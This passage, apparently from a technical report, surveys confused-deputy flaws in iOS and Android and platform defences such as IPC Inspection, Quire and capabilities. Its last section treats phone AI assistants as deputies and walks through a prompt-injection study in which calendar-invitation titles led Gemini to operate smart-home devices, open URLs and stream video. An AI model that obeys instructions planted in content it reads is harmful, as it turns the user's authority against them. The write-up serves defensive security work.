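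Unlike Android services, iOS daemons also can't tell apps apart by user ID, because all third-party iOS apps run as the same user, `mobile`, according to *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* (2015). A daemon can instead check with the system whether the caller has a certain entitlement. Deshotels calls entitlements a kind of capability, but they work more like Android permissions, because the daemon looks them up rather than the app presenting them.

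An entitlement check only helps if the wrong apps can't get the entitlement. In September 2017, Deshotels collected 5,683 popular free third-party apps. Between them, the apps had 17 entitlements that Apple gave only to selected developers, most of them not clearly documented. Uber's app had one that might have let it record the screen from the background, and Uber removed the entitlement after another researcher made it public. A reviewer therefore can't assume that only Apple's own software has an undocumented entitlement.

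### Searching for open methods with Kobold

Following paths through code, as Woodpecker does on Android, is harder on iOS because programs in Objective-C, the language of many daemons, choose which method to run while they are running. Deshotels, Carabas and colleagues (2020), in *Kobold*, took a different approach. Their tool, also called Kobold, lists the methods that apps might reach, then calls them from a test app and examines the replies. Deshotels' dissertation describes an earlier version, which worked as follows on iOS 11:

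1. Kobold extracted the list of permitted ports from the sandbox profile.
2. It extracted method names and argument types from the daemons' program files. NSXPC needs these declarations, so they remain in the finished program.
3. It used a system file to work out which daemon owned each port.
4. The test app tried the possible combinations of port and method. Apple's development tools forbid apps from making these calls, but the researchers removed the restriction by deleting a tag from a header file.
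5. Kobold recorded which methods replied. Some error messages named the entitlement that the caller lacked.

The dissertation reports 237 permitted ports in one place and 205 in another. The test app made 2,019 calls to 1,183 different methods, of which 553 could report that they had finished, but only 208 did. Of these, 123 required no entitlement, 77 required a specific one and eight required one that the error message did not name.

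The 123 open methods are candidates, since Apple may have intended apps to use many of them. To find the suspicious ones, Deshotels looked for ports where some methods required an entitlement and others did not. One port belonged to the service for mobile device management (MDM), which employers and schools use to control phones. On that port, 21 of the 71 methods that replied had no apparent entitlement requirement.

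Kobold led to three kinds of confused-deputy attack, which Deshotels confirmed on an iPod Touch without a jailbreak, meaning that Apple's restrictions were still in place:

- **Device management.** An app could block every website in every browser and demand a PIN that the user did not know. It could also turn off dictation or text replacement. This worked even if nobody had enrolled the device in MDM.
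- **File Provider.** This daemon handles apps such as Google Drive that offer files to other apps. It revealed which of these apps were installed and the random identifiers in their folder names. With an identifier, an attacker could guess file names and test each guess, because iOS gave a different error if the file did not exist.
- **Dictation.** An app without microphone permission could turn on the microphone for about a second. A bell rang, and the app did not receive the recording.

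These attacks differ greatly in severity. The dictation attack gave the app no audio, at least with the empty arguments Kobold supplied, while the website block could make a phone much less useful.

Apple (2018) fixed a File Provider flaw in iOS 12.1.1 with "improved entitlements". In iOS 12.4, Apple (2019) corrected an entitlement check that had let an app restrict access to websites. A course at University Politehnica of Bucharest lists both fixes as results of Kobold but does not list the dictation flaw.

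Kobold also found 14 crashes in ten daemons, three of which ran as root. A crash is not a confused-deputy attack, but one of these daemons also had a flaw in its screen-recording method, which normally refused callers without an entitlement. If the test app had called certain other methods first, the daemon instead asked the user for permission to record. A reviewer who tests each method once, in isolation, could miss such a flaw.

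The search was far from complete. More than half of the 1,183 methods had no way to report that they had finished, so Kobold could not determine whether apps could use them. It mostly sent empty arguments, which many methods reject. It covered only NSXPC, although daemons can also use XPC's older, lower-level interface. The blogger mykalseceng found both interfaces in use on a recent version of macOS.

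Apple has continued to fix flaws that may be similar. In iOS 26.2, it added entitlement checks to stop an app from reaching sensitive user data, according to the description on the vulnerability site Intruder. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6*, from July 2026, describes a flaw that could let an app delete files without permission through BackgroundAssets, a system component. Neither description has enough detail to show that a daemon acted as a confused deputy.

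### Checking what a request contains

A daemon can check the caller correctly and still do something dangerous with the caller's data. In *iService*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) criticise Kobold for ignoring this. Their tool starts from sensitive operations, such as moving a file, and determines whether a caller can control the important arguments and whether the service validates them.

One example is a macOS service that handles diagnostic logs. It accepted two file paths from the caller, loosened the permissions on the first file and then tried to move it to the second path. If a file already existed there, the move failed, but the first file kept its loosened permissions. An attacker could therefore name a protected file, make the move fail and overwrite the protected file to gain root access. Checking the second path before changing any permissions would have prevented this.

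Wang and colleagues examined 439 services in four versions of macOS. The tool reported 20 confused deputies, and the researchers found by hand that 11 were exploitable. Five of these were previously unknown. The results don't show how common these flaws are on iOS, because Mac programs can run outside the sandbox and reach services that an iPhone app may not be able to contact.

Data that looks harmless can also contain commands. Apple's NSPredicate is a small query language for tasks like filtering lists, but Beer and Groß (2022) explain that its queries have been able to call arbitrary methods since about 2007. If a privileged process runs a query from a less privileged one, the sender may be able to call methods with the privileged process's access. Beer and Groß found this technique in FORCEDENTRY, an attack that installed the Pegasus spyware on a Saudi activist's iPhone. The attack escaped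 the sandbox using only logic flaws, without corrupting memory. The security firm Trellix later found a large class of related flaws in iOS and macOS that could expose messages, location data and photos.

### Links that open another app

An iOS app can register a URL scheme, the part of an address before the colon. When the user follows a link with that scheme, iOS opens the app and passes it the whole address. The address can include a command and its details, so it works much like an Android intent sent to an exported activity.

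In an early example from 2010, the security researcher Nitesh Dhanjani showed that a web page could make Skype's iPhone app call a number chosen by the page's author and charge the call to the user's account. The page did this by loading an address that began with `skype:` and contained the number. If the user was logged in, Skype dialled without asking. Safari did ask before it passed an ordinary telephone link to Apple's Phone app, so a page could use Skype to avoid that confirmation.

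The app that receives a link has to prevent confused-deputy attacks, because iOS identifies the sending app only if both apps come from the same developer. The receiving app should treat the link as untrusted and ask the user before doing anything that costs money, sends data or changes an account. The prompt should show details such as the phone number, since the user may not have chosen them.

Apple also offers universal links, which are ordinary web addresses on a website that the developer has linked to the app. Another app can't claim the same address, but anyone can still write a link with details they choose. In Deshotels' sample, 1,376 apps (24%) had the entitlement that universal links require, though some may have used it for other features, such as sharing saved passwords with a website.

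### Shortcuts

Apple's Shortcuts app runs sequences of actions, such as finding a photo, resizing it and sending it to a friend. Users can write shortcuts themselves or import them from other people. When the app runs an imported shortcut, it follows a stranger's instructions and has access to data that the stranger does not. The app resembles the Android scripting app that Davi and colleagues attacked, except that the user chooses to run the shortcut.

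The usual protection is a prompt when a shortcut needs data. The user can choose Allow Once, Always Allow or Don't Allow, according to Apple's *Adjust basic privacy settings in Shortcuts on iPhone and iPad*. If the user chooses Always Allow, the prompt does not appear the next time the shortcut runs.

Before iOS 17.3, some actions could use sensitive data without this prompt. Apple fixed the flaw on January 22, 2024, by adding permission checks, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-23204* (2024). SecurityWeek's *Apple Shortcuts Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Information* reports that Jubaer Alnazi Jabin, a researcher at the security firm Bitdefender, had found that the background process for shortcuts could bypass Transparency, Consent and Control, Apple's system for asking users for permission to access their data.

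The attack used Expand URL, an action that finds the full address behind a shortened link, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click Shortcuts Vulnerability* (2024). A malicious shortcut could select a photo, convert it to text and send it to the attacker's website through this action. SC Media's *Malicious Apple Shortcuts could bypass security features to steal data* adds that files, contacts and the clipboard were also at risk. A reviewer who looked only for actions meant to send data could overlook Expand URL.

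Apple has since fixed several other flaws in Shortcuts. The first, in iOS 17.5, had the same effect as Jabin's, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2024-27855*. It's unclear from Apple's short descriptions whether the earlier fix had missed some actions or this flaw was a separate mistake.

Two later flaws let a shortcut get past sandbox restrictions. Apple fixed one in iOS 26 and iOS 18.7 by tightening the sandbox, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-43358*. It fixed the other in iOS 26.3 in February 2026. That flaw was a race condition involving symbolic links, which are files that point to other files (OffSeq's *CVE-2026-20677* reproduces Apple's description). In such a race, a program may check one target and then open another, as with BadResolve on Android.

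Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5 and iPadOS 26.5* (May 2026) describes the closest recent match to Jabin's flaw. A flaw in Shortcuts could let an app access sensitive user data, and Apple fixed it by adding a consent prompt. The same update stopped malicious apps from escaping their sandbox through App Intents, the framework apps use to offer actions to Shortcuts and Siri.

### How the evidence compares with Android's

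An iPhone probably has fewer entry points for a malicious app. Apple supplies all the pre-installed software, whereas most of the flaws Woodpecker found were in software added by phone manufacturers. Ordinary iOS apps also can't export services or content providers to unrelated apps. But the published counts aren't comparable, because Kobold's 123 methods include harmless ones, while Callix counted only paths to sensitive operations.

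Becker, Breuer and Hollick (2026) point out that on both iOS and Android, consent prompts offer only a yes-or-no choice about each resource, and the system loses control of the data once an app has read it. A prompt also protects the user only if the deputy triggers it on the requester's behalf. The dictation daemon and Shortcuts had access to protected resources but did not trigger a prompt for the requester, and neither did the Android camera apps in 2019.

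The largest difference from Android is how much outsiders can inspect. Researchers can read Android's shared source code, although manufacturers' additions are often closed. Apple publishes iOS system images, but researchers have to reconstruct the daemons' rules from compiled programs, and some tests need a jailbreak, which is not available for every version. Kobold got a clear reply from only 18% of the methods it tried, and its published search of iOS 11 is weak evidence about current versions. The small number of published iOS flaws therefore does not prove that iOS has fewer flaws than Android. For example, FORCEDENTRY's developers had a working sandbox escape before the research group Citizen Lab revealed the attack in September 2021.

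## Choosing a defence for the whole platform

Most of the repairs described so far depend on a developer noticing a flaw and fixing one component. Felt and colleagues wanted a defence that the operating system could apply to every app. It had to stop apps from re-delegating permissions, work with any programming language, and act while apps run instead of analysing their code beforehand. It also had to work without effort from careless developers and leave useful apps working. The last two requirements conflict, because a system that does not account for the developer's intent will sometimes block a deputy that is behaving properly.

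### Reducing a deputy's permissions

Felt and colleagues call their design IPC Inspection, where IPC stands for inter-process communication. When an app receives a message, it keeps only the permissions that both it and the sender hold. If Pₜ(A) is the set of permissions that app A holds at time t, R is the requester and D is the deputy, the rules are:

1. An app starts with the permissions the user granted it, P₀(A).
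2. If R sends D a message at time t, then Pₜ(D) = Pₜ₋₁(D) ∩ Pₜ₋₁(R).
3. The sender's permissions stay the same, so Pₜ(R) = Pₜ₋₁(R).

Suppose a game wants to send a text but lacks the permission. It asks a reminder app, which in turn asks a messenger app.

| Time | Event | Game | Reminder | Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three apps start | `ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION`, `RECORD_AUDIO` | `ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION`, `SEND_SMS` | `ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION`, `SEND_SMS`, `READ_CONTACTS` |
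| 1 | Game sends Reminder a message | No change | `ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION` | No change |
| 2 | Reminder sends Messenger a message | No change | No change | `ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION` |

When Messenger tries to send the text, Android refuses, because Reminder lost `SEND_SMS` at time 1 and passed that restriction on to Messenger. A check of the permissions the user originally granted to Reminder would have allowed the text. If Reminder had acted on its own initiative, Messenger would have kept `SEND_SMS` and sent the text. Reminder never gains the game's `RECORD_AUDIO`, because an intersection cannot add permissions.

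The contents of the message make no difference, which is useful in cases like the Settings app, where an attacker's message was identical to a legitimate one.

### Separate copies, single services and replies

If Messenger lost `SEND_SMS`, the user could no longer send texts from it either. IPC Inspection therefore starts a new instance of the deputy, with reduced permissions, to handle the message. The instance the user is working with keeps its full permissions. The two run in separate processes but share a user ID and files.

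The system can skip the new instance if the requester already has all the deputy's permissions. Felt and colleagues point out that this shortcut works only if users grant permissions at installation, because otherwise the deputy might request more permissions while running. Android has used run-time permissions since version 6.0, so IPC Inspection would now need more instances than it did in 2011.

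Some apps cannot run as several instances, such as a music player's playback service, which has to keep track of one playlist. The developer can declare such an app a singleton. The same instance then receives every message and loses more permissions each time, until it exits. If Messenger were a singleton, the game's request would stop the user from sending texts until Messenger restarted, and a malicious app could cause this deliberately.

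To prevent this, a developer can refuse messages from any app that lacks a chosen set of permissions. But this also excludes harmless apps. ScrobbleDroid, which posts the songs a user has played, would have needed four more permissions to keep using Android's Music app, even though the playback service did not use all four.

Replies are also messages, but IPC Inspection does not reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply. If it did, an app could lose permissions by calling another app. Beer Cloud, the app that identifies a beer from its barcode, gets the barcode from the ZXing scanner and then sends the beer's identity and the user's location to its server. ZXing has no location permission, so its reply would remove Beer Cloud's location permission just before Beer Cloud needed it.

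This exception leaves a gap, since a privileged app might act on a malicious reply. Felt and colleagues considered such attacks uncommon, but the LaunchAnyWhere flaw allowed one. Settings requested a new account and received a malicious intent in the reply, so IPC Inspection would probably not have stopped the attack.

### What privilege reduction stops and costs

Felt and colleagues built a prototype on Android 2.2 that blocked all the attacks they had developed against the core apps, without changes to those apps. They had to exempt the home-screen launcher, which would otherwise have reduced the permissions of every app the user opened.

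IPC Inspection restricts protected calls but not the sharing of data. A deputy that looked up the phone's location for its own purposes can still give the stored result to any app. Of 101 functions that required a dangerous or system-level permission, 69 performed an action and 32 returned data, so this gap affects a minority of them. A malicious deputy could also store a request and carry it out later with full permissions, but the design is meant only for honest deputies.

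In *XManDroid*, Bugiel, Davi and colleagues (2011) raise two further objections to IPC Inspection. The Linux kernel, not Android's permission system, enforces some permissions, including internet and Bluetooth access, and it is unclear how IPC Inspection would remove these. Bugiel and colleagues also expect apps to crash when a permission unexpectedly disappears, but this objection is weaker now because users can revoke run-time permissions and developers have to allow for that.

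A more basic problem is that IPC Inspection restricts even deputies that are already safe. ZXing asked the user before scanning, but IPC Inspection would still remove the camera permission from the ZXing instance that served Beer Cloud, and the scan would fail. Beer Cloud's developer would have to request camera permission just to ask ZXing for a scan. The defence would therefore lead one more app to hold the permission, and Beer Cloud could then use the camera directly, without ZXing's prompt.

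Similarly, a file manager that shared files through Gmail would have needed internet permission. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 were intentional deputies, requesters or both, and might have needed changes.

Felt and colleagues suggested that Android could ask the user to let a requester use a permission temporarily through the deputy. The prompt would need to show which requester had caused the deputy to lose the permission. The prototype recorded this information but did not include the prompt. With this prompt, Beer Cloud would no longer need camera permission, but the user might have to answer two prompts for one scan.

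### Passing on the chain of callers

*Quire*, by Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, describes a modified version of Android that gives deputies more discretion. Normally, if app A calls app B and B then calls service C, C can identify only B. Quire passes the whole chain of callers to C.

Suppose a malicious app without location permission calls a map app, which calls the phone's location service. The service checks every app in the chain and refuses the request because the malicious app lacks the permission. The map app's developer does not have to anticipate the attack. Up to this point, Quire has the same effect as IPC Inspection.

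But the map app may remove its caller from the chain and make the request in its own name. With Quire, ZXing could ask the user, drop Beer Cloud from the chain and use the camera under its own authority, so Beer Cloud would not need camera permission. Quire also doesn't need separate instances, because it restricts the request rather than the app. A music player could serve several requesters at once without losing any permissions.

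The disadvantage is that Quire relies on developers to decide when to drop the caller, and a developer who does so without a proper check creates a confused deputy again. Felt and colleagues object that Quire does not force developers to comply. Still, the default is safe, and a developer has to override it deliberately. In the prototype, developers also had to mark each method that should carry the chain, but Dietz and colleagues intended a finished version to do this automatically.

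An app can lie about who called it, but adding names to the call chain only reduces what the app can do. It cannot hide its own identity, because the next app gets that from Binder. A service can also save the chain with a queued request and use it later. This could have prevented the `start-in-vsync` flaw, in which Android lost the caller's identity when it moved the work to another thread.

### Monitoring communication between apps

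A third approach is to have the system check messages against a central policy. XManDroid keeps a graph of apps and system components, linked by the communications between them. Before Android delivers a message, XManDroid checks whether the new link would complete a path the policy forbids.

Bugiel and colleagues describe an extended version of the monitor from 2012. One of its rules prevents a third-party app that can monitor phone calls but cannot use the internet from communicating with a third-party app that can use the internet but cannot monitor calls. The rule applies whether the second app is an honest deputy or an accomplice, so the monitor can also stop collusion.

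In the 2011 test, 20 students used 50 popular apps. The monitor denied 98 of the 3,824 communications it checked (2.6%), and Bugiel and colleagues found that all 98 were mistakes. Three components accounted for 91 of them: a custom home-screen launcher, Android's power service and its settings database. The students noticed the disruption despite the low denial rate.

The 2012 test involved 25 users and 50 apps, and Bugiel and colleagues observed no false denials. The monitor could now withhold individual values from shared system components, a feature that was not ready for the first test. A new rule also let apps launch one another with messages that contained no extra data. Malicious apps could exploit this exception by using a series of empty messages as a code.

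Finding no false denials is encouraging, but 50 apps is a small sample. Even if the users had noticed every problem, the true share of affected apps could plausibly be as high as 6%.

The 2012 version also controlled files and network sockets, so it could stop attacks like the one on the Android Scripting Environment. It detected every attack in the test, but the researchers had written rules for those attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. IPC Inspection needs no such rules and can block unforeseen attacks. The monitor was fast enough for ordinary use, adding about 6 milliseconds on average for a new decision and less than half a millisecond for a stored one.

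### Following calls and data

IPC Inspection and Quire both build on stack inspection, a technique from Java. When code requests a protected operation, Java can examine the call stack, which lists the functions that are still running, and refuse if any of them lacks permission. This works within one program, but on Android each message between processes starts a new stack, so the original requester no longer appears on it. The same happens when a request waits in a queue.

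Taint tracking follows data instead of calls. TaintDroid, a research version of Android, labels private data such as the phone's location and warns the user when labelled data is about to leave the phone. It can therefore detect a deputy leaking a stored location, which IPC Inspection and Quire would miss. However, Bugiel and colleagues note that it cannot detect leaks through covert channels. For example, one app could send information to another by changing the phone's volume setting in an agreed pattern.

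To stop confused deputies more generally, a system would have to label the requester's message and determine whether it influenced a protected call. Tracking data alone would miss cases like Samsung's reset app, which erased the phone when a certain message arrived, although no data passed from the message to the erasing function.

The system would also have to track how messages affect which code runs. Felt and colleagues report that tracking both, in a way that works for any language, makes programs more than ten times slower. The labels would also spread to so much data that the system would block many harmless actions.

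The table compares how the main designs handle three situations.

| Defence | An honest deputy makes a protected call for another app | An honest deputy shares private data it had stored | Two malicious apps collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC Inspection | Blocks the call | Does not block it | Does not block it |
| Quire | Blocks the call unless the deputy acts in its own name | Does not block it | Does not block it |
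| Runtime monitor | Blocks it if a rule applies | Blocks it if a rule applies | Blocks it if a rule applies |
| TaintDroid | Does not block the call | Warns if the data is about to leave the phone | Warns if labelled data is about to leave the phone |

### Asking the user

A prompt can help users tell a legitimate request from an attack when the system cannot, but only if it identifies the requester and the action requested. If a malicious app triggers the camera app and the prompt names only the camera app, most users will see no reason to refuse.

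Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this with PayBuddy, a payment app for Quire. A game sends PayBuddy a purchase order, and PayBuddy shows the user the price and the name of the game. The name comes from the operating system, so the game cannot pretend to be another app. The game also signs the order, which prevents PayBuddy from changing it. PayBuddy contacts the payment server only after the user agrees.

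Prompts work best for occasional decisions that a user can judge, such as whether to pay a certain amount. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that some users approve any dialog without reading it. Frequent prompts would probably make this worse, which is a problem for any design that shows a prompt whenever a deputy acts for a less privileged app.

### The case for capabilities

The designs so far leave the deputy with ambient authority and try to detect when it uses that authority for someone else. Capabilities instead change how the deputy gets its authority, as in Hardy's solution for the compiler.

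Miller and colleagues trace the advantage to the absence of ambient authority and to a property they call "no designation without authority", meaning that a requester cannot name a resource without providing the right to use it. An attacker therefore cannot trick a deputy by naming a resource the attacker is not allowed to access.

A capability system would have protected HTC's text-message service, which sent texts for any app that supplied a number. The requesting app would have had to supply a capability for sending the text, and an app without one could not have made the request. The service's developer would not have needed to add a permission check or know about confused deputies.

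Capabilities could also handle Beer Cloud better than IPC Inspection does. A capability can refer to a service as well as a file or device. Beer Cloud could hold a capability to request a scan from ZXing, and only ZXing would hold one for the camera, so neither app would need more authority than its task required.

Miller and colleagues also answer two common objections:

- **Capabilities cannot be taken back.** Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a resource. She can give him a capability for a go-between that forwards his requests, and later tell the go-between to stop. Bob still has his capability, but it no longer does anything.
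- **Capabilities can spread without limit.** In the systems they favour, one program can pass a capability to another only if it already has a capability to communicate with it. Isolating a group of programs therefore also prevents them from passing capabilities to outsiders.

Felt and colleagues rejected capabilities for another reason. A deputy usually has some capabilities of its own, and a badly written deputy might use these when it should use the requester's. Security would still depend on developers being careful, although they would have fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

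### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk examined the limits of capabilities mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a small programming language in which pieces of code with different levels of authority run in turn and share memory, and the attacker writes one of the pieces.

A program is free from confused-deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every memory location the attacker wants to change:

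1. The final value is the same whatever code the attacker writes.
2. The attacker could have written the final value there directly.

Hardy's compiler fails both conditions under ordinary access control. The customer's choices affect what is written to the billing file, and the customer could not have written to that file directly. Capabilities stop this attack because the customer cannot obtain a reference to the billing file. But Rajani and colleagues found three kinds of attack that capabilities do not stop. In each one, the deputy already has a reference to the protected location, so the attacker does not need to supply it.

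Two of the alternatives in the table use provenance tracking, a form of taint tracking. One tracks only data, while the other also tracks the decisions that determine which code runs.

| What the attacker controls | Do capabilities stop it? | Does tracking data stop it? | Does tracking data and decisions stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes to, as with Hardy's compiler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
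| The value that the deputy copies to a fixed location | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which of two fixed values the deputy writes | No | No | Yes |
| The value that the deputy writes through a reference already stored in memory | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row could describe a web server that puts an attacker's text into a protected database. The third row resembles the flaw in Android's Settings app, which let a message turn WiFi on or off. Settings needs the authority to switch WiFi so that its own buttons work, so giving it a capability would not by itself have prevented the attack. IPC Inspection prevented it by removing the permission while Settings handled another app's message.

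Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop every attack in their model if neither the deputy's code nor the memory at the start of the program contains a reference to any protected location that the attacker wants to change. The deputy then never obtains such a reference, so it cannot write to these locations for anyone.

They describe these conditions as extremely strong, and few useful deputies could meet them. Hardy's compiler, for example, has to write to its own records. However, the definition lets a developer mark some code as intentionally open to influence. The compiler's billing code could qualify, since a customer should be able to increase the charge by submitting a larger file.

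Even without these conditions, tracking both data and decisions stops every attack in the model, but it also blocks some harmless programs and is slower than tracking data alone.

This result shows that an attacker may not need to name a forbidden resource to misuse a deputy. It is consistent with the narrower claim by Miller and colleagues that an attacker cannot misuse a deputy by naming one. The model covers only changes to protected data, so it does not establish how well capabilities prevent a deputy from revealing secrets.

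### What Android adopted

Android has no general equivalent of IPC Inspection, and Binder still identifies only the latest caller, not the full chain that Quire provides. Android also does not check each message against a graph of earlier communications, the way XManDroid does.

Google has adopted some of the same ideas on a smaller scale. PendingIntents and grants of access to a single file both resemble capabilities. Android 16's redirection protection checks the permissions of two apps, but only for an intent nested inside another. Android's run-time prompts name the app that requests a permission, which may not be the app that benefits.

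Google also fixed several of the flaws that Felt and colleagues reported. In their reports on Desk Clock and Music, the researchers proposed that each service require its callers to hold the relevant permission. This check protects one service in a similar way to IPC Inspection, but a developer has to add it.

It is unclear why Google did not adopt the broader designs. IPC Inspection would have raised the same concerns about compatibility and speed that led Google's engineers to reject length prefixes for all data sent between processes, but there is no direct evidence that these concerns were the reason.

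Browser makers also chose a limited form of privilege reduction. By 2011, Firefox, Safari and Chrome withheld location access from a website that another site had loaded in a frame, even if the user had already granted it. The user had to approve access again for that combination of sites. Felt and colleagues wanted browsers to extend this rule to other permissions and to separate windows.

Developers of Android deputies therefore still have to apply these ideas themselves. If every legitimate requester should already have the permission, the deputy can require it. If some should not, as with Beer Cloud, the deputy can ask the user and show which app made the request. For a task that involves one file, the deputy can require the requester to grant it access to that file, and use only that grant to open it. If the deputy uses its own access instead, it can open a file that the requester has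 no right to use, as Hardy's compiler did.

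## Testing an AI assistant on a phone as a deputy

An AI assistant that can read email, open apps and control home heating has more authority than most of the deputies described so far. It also takes requests in ordinary language, so any text it reads could contain a request. A reviewer can still ask the four questions for recognising a deputy, starting with what authority the assistant holds.

### Where an assistant's authority comes from

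Like any app, an assistant has permissions of its own, such as access to the microphone. It may also use the user's online accounts, call functions that other apps offer it, and operate other apps by reading the screen and pressing buttons. The table shows who authorises each of these as of late 2026.

| Source of authority | Who authorises it | What the authorisation does not settle |
|---|---|---|
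| The assistant's own permissions | The user, mostly through run-time prompts | Which of the assistant's tasks may use them |
| The user's accounts | The user, by connecting a service to the assistant | What strangers may write in those accounts |
| AppFunctions on Android | Android, which lets only approved assistants call other apps; the user can restrict this | Whose words led to the call |
| App Intents on iOS | The app's developer, who chooses the actions and can require authentication or confirmation | Whose words led to the call |
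| Gemini's screen automation | Google, through a list of apps | What other people write in those apps |
| An accessibility service | The user, by hand in the settings app | What the service does with the screen |

On Android 16 and later, AppFunctions let an app offer assistants specific functions, such as creating a note or sending a message. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, an app can call its own functions, but it needs the privileged permission `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` to find and call those of other apps. Android grants this permission only to authorised system assistants, so an ordinary malicious app can't call another app's functions directly. Gemini, Google's assistant, can use AppFunctions only through a developer preview. Until a developer publishes an app's connection to Gemini, only testers the developer has listed can use it.

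The user's control over these calls depends partly on the app. Google's developer reference page *AppFunctionManager* describes a setting added in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface. If a developer sets it to true, declaring that the app supports user control while it runs, Android no longer gives the assistant "always allow" access at installation. If the developer sets it to false or omits it, the assistant gets that access by default, although the user can still restrict or block it in the system settings. A reviewer should therefore check for a missing setting, as with exported components on older versions of Android.

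The permission identifies the calling program, but not who influenced the call. In one of Google's examples, a user asks an assistant to find a recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant searches the email app, then calls the shopping app with values taken from Lisa's message. Lisa has no permissions on the phone, yet her text supplies the arguments of a protected call. The user wanted that, but if her email also contained an instruction to do something else and the assistant followed it, the other app would receive the call from the same authorised caller.

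App Intents raise the same problem on iOS. A developer can require the user to unlock the phone or confirm the action before it runs. Neither measure identifies who wrote a message that led Siri to choose the action, so the confirmation has to show what will happen in enough detail for the user to spot a mistake.

Gemini can also operate some apps that have no functions for it to call. It opens the app on a virtual screen, taps through the steps and stops just before checkout so the user can confirm. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, reports that Google began with six apps in March 2026. By November, Google's list had 114 apps on the stable version of Android 17 and 20 more in a test version, although Gemini could not yet operate all of them.

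An app on the list must also have the same signing certificate as on Google Play. This prevents a malicious app from taking the name of a listed app that isn't installed, a tactic that defeated some of the checks Deng and colleagues examined. However, an app's place on the list doesn't guarantee that the content inside it is safe. A restaurant or seller that writes its own descriptions on a listed app could get Gemini to read its text without installing anything on the phone.

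Google is preparing more controls. *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, August 2026) describes a new settings page for tracking the AI agents on a phone, including other companies' agents. *Android's most powerful app permission* (Digital Trends) describes a permission, found in inactive text in an earlier beta, that would let a trusted app see and operate selected apps while the phone is locked. Users might have to enter a PIN before connecting such an app. A PIN can confirm that the owner approved the connection, but not that they approved each later action.

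### Spoken commands and accessibility services

Phone assistants were confused deputies before they used language models. *Your Voice Assistant Is Mine* (Diao et al., 2014) describes an Android app with no permissions that sent an intent to open Google Voice Search, then played a recorded command through the phone's speaker, such as an instruction to call a number. Google Voice Search picked up the command through the microphone and placed the call. The attack could dial numbers even when a password protected the phone, because of a mistake in how Google's app checked the phone's state.

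Android would have blocked this app from placing a call directly, but the app could still play a spoken command, because playing audio requires no permission. Binder could identify the app that opened Google Voice Search, but the command itself arrived through the air with no calling identity attached. The assistant treated any voice it heard as the user's.

Accessibility services, which help people who have difficulty using a screen, carry a related risk because they can read what other apps display and press those apps' buttons. Malicious apps have posed as useful tools, persuaded users to turn on this access, and used it to operate other apps, including banking apps.

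The malicious service is not a confused deputy, since it works for the attacker and uses access that the user gave it. The banking app is a closer match, because it has authority over the user's account and uses that authority in response to taps from a program the bank never authorised. But the user agreed to let the service press buttons, so it is debatable whether the service lacked the right to make the request.

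Android now restricts users from turning on accessibility services during calls with unknown contacts, according to Help Net Security's *Android’s strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout* (2026). This makes it harder for a scammer to talk someone into granting this access, but it doesn't narrow what the access covers. A non-malicious assistant that works through an accessibility service has the same broad access and can use it for someone else by mistake.

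### Calendar invitations

Prompt injection is text in material a language model reads that the model treats as an instruction. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used it to control Gemini through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacker had to know the target's email address. For an invitation, the target's calendar settings also had to accept the sender, and some settings accepted everyone. A typical attack worked as follows:

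1. The attacker sent an invitation with an instruction in its title.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events.
3. Gemini's calendar agent fetched the events, and the title became part of the conversation that the model worked from.
4. The user replied with an ordinary word such as "thanks", and Gemini carried out the instruction.

The attack got past one of Google's safeguards by waiting for the user's reply. Gemini had a main model, called the orchestrator, and separate agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its context private. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's answer, which contained the event title the attacker had written.

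The sender could therefore use much more than the calendar. The researchers opened a window, turned on a boiler and switched on lights through Google Home. On Android, Gemini could also open other apps. It opened the browser at an address the researchers controlled, which revealed the user's approximate location and started a download. In another test, the address included the titles of six of the user's meetings.

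Gemini also opened a Zoom link for the attacker. Zoom followed the link into the attacker's meeting and used its camera permission to stream video of the user, so both apps acted as deputies. Skype's iPhone app had the same weakness as Zoom in 2010, when it placed calls for web pages. Checking which app opened the link would not have helped Zoom, since Gemini might have opened the same link for a user who wanted to join.

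Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats, first with the defences they found in early 2025 and then assuming that Google had added several more.

| Threat | Original risk | Estimated risk with more defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading as a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, turning on a boiler or lights, locating the user | High | Low |
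| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 threats (71%) were rated high risk or worse, although the paper gives the figure as 73%. The ratings combine impact with likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The scores cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and how much the user has to do. A typical attack, as the paper describes it, scores (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, which is above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

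With more defences, the researchers expected the average to fall to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 1.17. This is just below 1.2, where "moderately likely" begins, so one more point on any factor would have raised the six medium risks in the table to high. They also estimated these scores without testing attacks on a defended system, so the lower ratings are weak evidence that the defences would work.

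The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers had demonstrated the techniques on the working product, using their own accounts, though Google called them theoretical in its statement.

### Notifications and a mistaken "yes"

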